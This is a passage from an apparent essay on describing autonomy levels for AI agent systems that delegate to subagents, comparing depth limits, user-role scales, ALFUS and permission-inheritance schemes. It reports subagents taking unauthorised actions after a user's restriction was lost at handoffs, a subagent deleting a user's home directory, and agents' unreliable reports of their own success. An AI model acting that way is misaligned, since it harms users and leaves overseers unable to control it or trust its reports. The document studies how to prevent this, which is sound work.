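| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 1.5% | 32.0% |
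| 3 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 39.5% |

On average, a single agent took unauthorised actions in 0.4% of tasks and a network of eight agents without a supervisor did so in less than 1%, so the number of agents doesn't explain the increase. The deeper trees did complete more of the required tasks, 98.6% at depth 3 compared with 93.9% at depth 1.

Xu and colleagues found that more than seven in ten losses of the user's instructions happened at the first handoff, whatever the depth of the tree. Deeper trees mostly seem to have given agents more opportunities to violate a restriction that had already been lost. They also had more handoffs and tool calls, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

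In trees that used only GPT-5.6 Sol, the user's restriction often disappeared from the instructions, but the workers seldom did anything forbidden. When Sol led the weaker Nano workers, the workers took unauthorised actions in up to 39.5% of tasks. A grade based on how the lead model behaves alone would not reveal this risk.

A common recommendation is to let permissions shrink but never grow as they pass down the chain (Tomašev and colleagues; *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*). In Xu and colleagues' tests, this stopped all the unauthorised actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the agents needed to make. Parents couldn't predict what the agents below would need, so they gave them too few permissions. Comparing each call with the user's original request worked better overall. It reduced unauthorised actions for every set of models and lowered the completion rate by only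 1.6 percentage points.

### In defence of a fixed scale

A supporter of fixed levels could fairly reply that depth alone does not determine risk. Xu and colleagues recount that in July 2026, a user asked Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the user's files, which the request had never authorised. Codex's default depth limit had been 1 the month before, so the subagent was probably only one split below the main agent, and that low depth would have been falsely reassuring.

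The number of agents that can do serious harm is often more informative than the depth of the tree. Suppose each agent with dangerous permissions independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. If all 1,365 agents in a tree of depth 5 have such permissions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 75%. If only five do, the chance is about 0.5%, lower than the 2% for a tree of depth 2 in which all 21 agents have them.

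Molly Wang shows how a system could keep the number that low. If each agent with authority starts an average of four subagents, and each subagent has a 20% chance of getting authority too, then each agent with authority produces an average of 0.8 more. The expected total number of agents with authority is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, including the first, even with no depth limit. At a 30% chance, the average is 1.2 and the number can grow indefinitely. The calculation assumes that agents get authority and fail independently, but a flaw in a model they all share could make several fail at once.

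Six simple levels are also easier to remember than a diagram of the software, which helps someone in a car who needs to know immediately whether to watch the road. An agent's user may likewise want to know above all whether to stay available. Users can also learn that from scales based on user roles or several axes, without tiers.

The defence is a good argument against using depth as the grade, since an agent at depth 5 can be harmless and one at depth 1 can delete a home directory, but it doesn't justify ignoring depth altogether. When every agent had the same permissions, going from depth 2 to depth 5 raised the chance of disaster from 2% to 75%. A company could safely ignore depth only if something else kept it from increasing the risk, such as a rule that subagents never get dangerous permissions.

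## Ways to describe autonomy without fixing the number of tiers

Several scales for AI agents grade something other than the tiers of driving, such as how a person can intervene or what the agent can change. To be useful here, a grade must still mean something when a subagent does the work.

### The role of the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by what the user does while the agent works.

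| Level | User's role | How the user takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator | plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | collaborator | shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | consultant | gives feedback and preferences when the agent asks |
| 4 | approver | approves consequential actions and removes obstacles, such as a missing password |
| 5 | observer | reads the logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

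Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same agent, the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3, the agent might ask what kind of report the user wants. At level 4, it picks a format and asks the user for a yes or no. They therefore treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent can operate at a low level.

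This scale has no tiers, so the arguments against dividing a tree into tiers don't apply to it. Like J3016's levels, though, it doesn't show how much the agent has delegated, because an agent stays at level 4 as long as its user approves the same things.

### When the user is another agent

On this scale, the user is whoever makes the request, even another agent. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot consults a specialised medical agent. The chatbot is then the medical agent's user.

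Suppose that in the migration to a new database library, every subagent has to ask its immediate user before doing anything consequential, which puts each subagent at level 4. If the main agent answers all the requests itself, no person approves anything the subagents do. If it has to forward requests about passwords, a person approves some very small changes deep in the tree. The amount of human control differs between these cases even though the subagents' levels are the same.

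A subagent at depth 3 is four requests away from the person who started the work, and each request has its own user role. A grade for the subagent should therefore specify whether its approver is a person and, if not, which actions still need a person's approval. It would be safer for an ordinary program to intercept those actions and ask the person directly than to rely on the agents in between to forward the approval requests.

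The same ambiguity affects the test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then increases user involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. This help can come from another AI agent. A subagent that succeeds only with its parent's advice gets a lower level when tested alone, but the pair may get level 5 when tested together. The evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as part of the agent before assigning a level.

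*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which an agent is autonomous only if nobody retains authority over it, wherever its goals came from. A subagent that its parent can stop isn't autonomous in this sense, even if it chose all its own subgoals. The definition usefully separates who set a goal from who can end the work, but by itself it doesn't distinguish a parent that checks every step from one that checks none.

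### ALFUS and its three axes

A much older framework does take subtasks into account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, mainly with robotic vehicles in mind. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, point out that a washing machine needs no human help during a wash, yet nobody would call it highly autonomous. ALFUS therefore scores a system on three axes:

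- *Human independence* includes the share of the mission during which an operator intervenes and the share of the plan that a person wrote beforehand.
- *Mission complexity* includes the width and depth of the task tree, the amount of collaboration and the knowledge required.
- *Environmental complexity* includes how hard it is to find an acceptable action. One proposed measure divides the number of available choices by the number that would work. In an open field where every direction is acceptable, the result is 1. If only one of five routes works, it is 5.

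The framework thus measures depth instead of fixing it in advance. The full decomposition of a military mission has at least nine layers, from an army division down to a single actuator. Huang and colleagues also describe a simplified version with three layers: group tasks, vehicle tasks and skills. They present this as one option that needs more investigation, and their guidelines allow several group layers if a system needs them. An early ALFUS paper by Messina and Albus also used three categories: subsystems, systems and systems of systems. These are sizes of system, so they don't correspond to strategic, tactical and operational control.

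To score a mission, an evaluator splits it into subtasks until they are detailed enough to assess, then scores the lowest ones. In one example from a reconnaissance mission, a subtask scores 6 on a measure with weight 1 and 8 on a measure with weight 1.2, giving a combined score of (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. The evaluator then averages the scores of neighbouring subtasks to score their parent, and repeats this up to the mission.

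Averaging is a flawed way to score recursive agents because the result depends on how the agent groups its subtasks. Suppose three subtasks score 2, 2 and 8 for human independence. If all three are directly under the mission, the mission scores 4. If the agent first groups the two low-scoring subtasks under a parent, that parent scores 2 and the mission scores (2 + 8) / 2 = 5. The extra split makes the mission look more autonomous, although the work is the same. Weighting each branch by its number of lowest-level subtasks would restore the score of 4, but in 2007 Huang and colleagues still had no rules for weights and gave every subtask a weight of one.

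Even a corrected average can hide the subtask that matters most. If a person controls 19 subtasks completely (score 0) and the agent deletes files without supervision in the twentieth (score 10), the average is 0.5. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a minimum or maximum sometimes works better than an average. They also consider a single index for all three axes too simple, and they leave open how scores for low-level tasks should affect the scores for higher-level tasks. For a recursive agent, it would make sense to keep the axes separate and report the highest human independence score along with the task that received it.

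### Agency and orchestration

In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) proposes two axes for coding agents, arguing that a single ladder confuses how far a person lets one agent go with how well that person coordinates many. The first, *agency*, runs from suggesting changes to pursuing a goal through repeated attempts. The second, *orchestration*, runs from one agent to a manager agent that starts others from a queue of work and calls a person only when something goes wrong.

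This is a practitioner's proposal without a formal test, but the distinction is useful because a large number of agents doesn't imply much independence. Osmani describes teams that run dozens of agents while a person still coordinates every dependency by hand.

Orchestration and depth can vary separately, however. A script that starts 300 subagents at depth 1 involves much more orchestration than a chain of four agents, each handing work to the next, but the chain is deeper. Osmani also combines the two axes into six levels, with parallel delegation at level 4 and the manager agent at level 5. This makes the scheme easier to remember but returns to a single scale, on which an agent that hands one small search to one subagent has no obvious place.

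Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use "agency" differently, to mean what an agent can see and affect. They combine the five user roles with five grades of agency:

1. The agent works only with the text it receives.
2. It uses safe local tools.
3. It reads outside sources.
4. It makes outside changes that are easy to undo.
5. It makes outside changes that are costly to undo, such as payments.

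One example is a system that sorts incoming documents for a public organisation. One subagent summarises each document and another writes a justification for sending it to a particular department. When the system is confident, it emails the document to the department without asking (user as observer). When confidence is low, a member of staff reviews the case first (user as approver). The level of autonomy depends on the case, so the same agents work at both levels on the same day.

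Safin and Balta say that delegating to a subagent raises the whole system's autonomy, because the subagent replaces a person who would have done that part. This makes sense for their document system. But if an agent delegates work it would otherwise have done itself, the subagent doesn't replace a person, so the task tree gets deeper without making the system more autonomous.

Another scale from 2026, in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, has six levels based on the rights a system exercises without a human. Tool use begins at level 3, actions at level 4 and delegation at level 5. An agent that sends out subagents only to read documents doesn't fit this order, because it can delegate but can't change anything. The book recommends choosing the level separately for each class of task, which would at least distinguish such an agent from one that makes payments.

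### A description for each task

Scales like these still leave the designer of a task tree to decide how much autonomy each agent should get. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out that the common software for connecting agents doesn't specify this by itself. Some systems already vary the level. The mining system in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* has three settings (suggest, act after approval, and act automatically), and its operators can choose one for each agent and type of situation.

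A fuller description could answer five questions about every task:

- **Who set the goal?** It may be the user, the parent agent or a document that the parent read.
- **Who can approve the task or stop it?** The answer should name a person or an agent, since "the user" could be either.
- **What permissions does the agent have, and which can it pass on?** An agent may be competent to use a tool but not to judge who else should have it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest separate permissions for granting permissions.
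- **How much further can it split the task, and how much can it spend?**
- **Who takes over if it fails?**

Osmani recommends a similar contract before each run. The contract also specifies what the agent should leave alone, when it should stop and what evidence would show that it had succeeded. The evidence matters because an agent's own report of success is often unreliable.

It's impractical to fill in five answers by hand for each of a thousand subtasks, but a subtask can inherit its parent's answers, so people only have to write down the exceptions. Inheritance needs a few rules. By default, a child's permissions are a subset of its parent's. If the parent may split its task *k* more times, the child may split its own task *k* − 1 times. The children's budgets together can't exceed what the parent has left. Anyone who can stop the parent can also stop the child.

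The budget rule caps the number of agents, which the depth rule does not. If every agent costs at least 10 cents to run, a $20 budget allows at most 200 agents, whatever the shape of the tree.

Existing access-control methods can express much of this. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines delegation chains limited to a fixed length *K*, along with delegation that expires, applies only under certain conditions, or needs approval from several people. These types can be combined, so a subagent might have access to one file for an hour with no right to pass that access on.

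Tomašev and colleagues propose another safeguard for long chains, called a "liability firebreak". At set points, an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything below it in the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. Asking a person seems more practical for software, since an agent can't pay compensation itself and its operator would have to agree to pay.

Someone also has to be responsible for the description as a whole. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this responsibility to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. It also recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable, so the description may change over time.

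### A deep agent and a shallow one

The migration agent is a good example of a deep agent. For a shallow one, suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers and starts one subagent to read each invoice. All the details below are invented.

| | Database migration | Supplier payments |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goals | A person sets the overall goal, and agents set the subgoals | A person sets the payment rules, and the main agent assigns the invoices |
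| Who can approve or stop the work | A person approves the choice of library, any password query and the removal of the old library, and can stop every agent | A person approves payments above $1,000 and can stop every agent |
| Permissions passed down | Read documentation, and edit and test a disposable copy of the code | Read one invoice |
| Permissions kept at the top | None for the live service, since a person installs the result | Make payments |
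| Limits | Depth 4, $40 of computing | Depth 1, $5 of computing and $10,000 of payments a day |
| Who takes over on failure | The parent agent, then the main agent, then a person | A member of the finance staff |

The migration's 14 tasks need one set of default answers and three exceptions, one for each kind of approval. The exception for password queries applies at any depth, so nobody has to predict that the agent will need to correct such a query at depth 4.

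Both main agents are at level 4 on the scale of user roles, because a person approves certain consequential actions, but their risks are very different. If the migration goes wrong, the company can throw away the copy. The payment agent could send $10,000 a day to the wrong accounts without approval if every payment were below $1,000. A supplier could also avoid approval by splitting a $2,400 invoice into three of $800 each. The daily limit would cap the loss, and a depth limit would make no difference.

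The answers are only useful if something enforces them. An instruction telling a subagent not to make payments is weaker than a program that withholds the payment tool. Rombaut studied 13 coding agents and found that five could start subagents. In one of those five, OpenCode, the surrounding program enforced the tool permissions of specialised subagents. Current software can therefore enforce at least part of such a description.

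### The case for a single ladder

A description with five answers per task is more informative than a level, but much harder to use. A buyer comparing two products may find that one has better approvals and the other tighter permissions, with no obvious way to rank them, whereas a single scale of levels gives a quick answer. VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* calls SAE's standard perhaps the most successful framework for classifying autonomy, and describes the main task as creating a shared language for handing responsibility to machines.

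Levels can convey a lot in a few words. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its agents at level 2 of Mirsky's six-level scale, which means they can carry out well-defined subtasks but can't reliably recognise when to hand over to a person. Working out this failure from a list of permissions would take much longer.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the strongest practical argument in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Their framework is for ExxonMobil, which has to review many AI systems and includes lawyers and risk specialists in the reviews. They argue that people will apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it, so they settled on five levels. To keep the levels stable as technology changes, they also leave out details of a system's architecture. Decomposition depth could easily be one of those details, since a better model might do in one attempt what used to take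 three splits.

Their framework partly answers this objection, because it separates what a system can do from what a company allows it to do. The same distinction applies to depth. A depth *limit* is a permission, so a company can keep it when it installs a new model.

Levels also make rules easier to write. A regulator could require independent testing at level 4 and above, and Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate covers a particular set of tools and a particular environment, so a subagent with different tools would probably need its own. Delegation also makes the levels harder to define in a rule. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes this problem for the human oversight requirement in the EU's AI Act. A standard for applying the requirement can't just say "a human approves", because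 it has to define effective oversight for a chain of agents whose intermediate results no person sees.

### A ladder with a depth limit

A ladder stays short when a depth limit is added to it. A reader can tell from a label such as "Approver, depth 4" how many times agents may split the work again after the person's original request. The limit is also easy to check, because the program that starts subagents can count the splits. If a single agent opens nested subtasks within its own context, as Spine's does, the program has to count those too.

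But for the two agents in the table, the label would point the wrong way. The migration would be "approver, depth 4" and the payment agent "approver, depth 1", so a cautious buyer might well prefer the payment agent. The missing information is the most serious thing that any agent in the tree can do without a person's approval. Safin and Balta's grades of agency can supply it:

| | User's role | Depth limit | Highest grade of agency without a person's approval |
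|---|---|---|---|
| Database migration | approver | 4 | 3 (reads outside sources) |
| Supplier payments | approver | 1 | 5 (makes changes that are costly to undo) |

These two agents differ more in the third column of answers than in the second. Depth still matters when dangerous permissions can pass down the tree, so a rule could use both depth and action grade. For example, it could forbid any agent below depth 1 from taking a grade 5 action unless a person approves it.

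A ladder with a depth limit is nearly as convenient as a ladder alone, but it isn't much use for judging risk until the grade of agency is added. A label with these three items would probably be enough for a customer choosing between products. Anyone who has to run the system would still need the answers for each task, particularly about who takes over on failure, which none of the three items covers.
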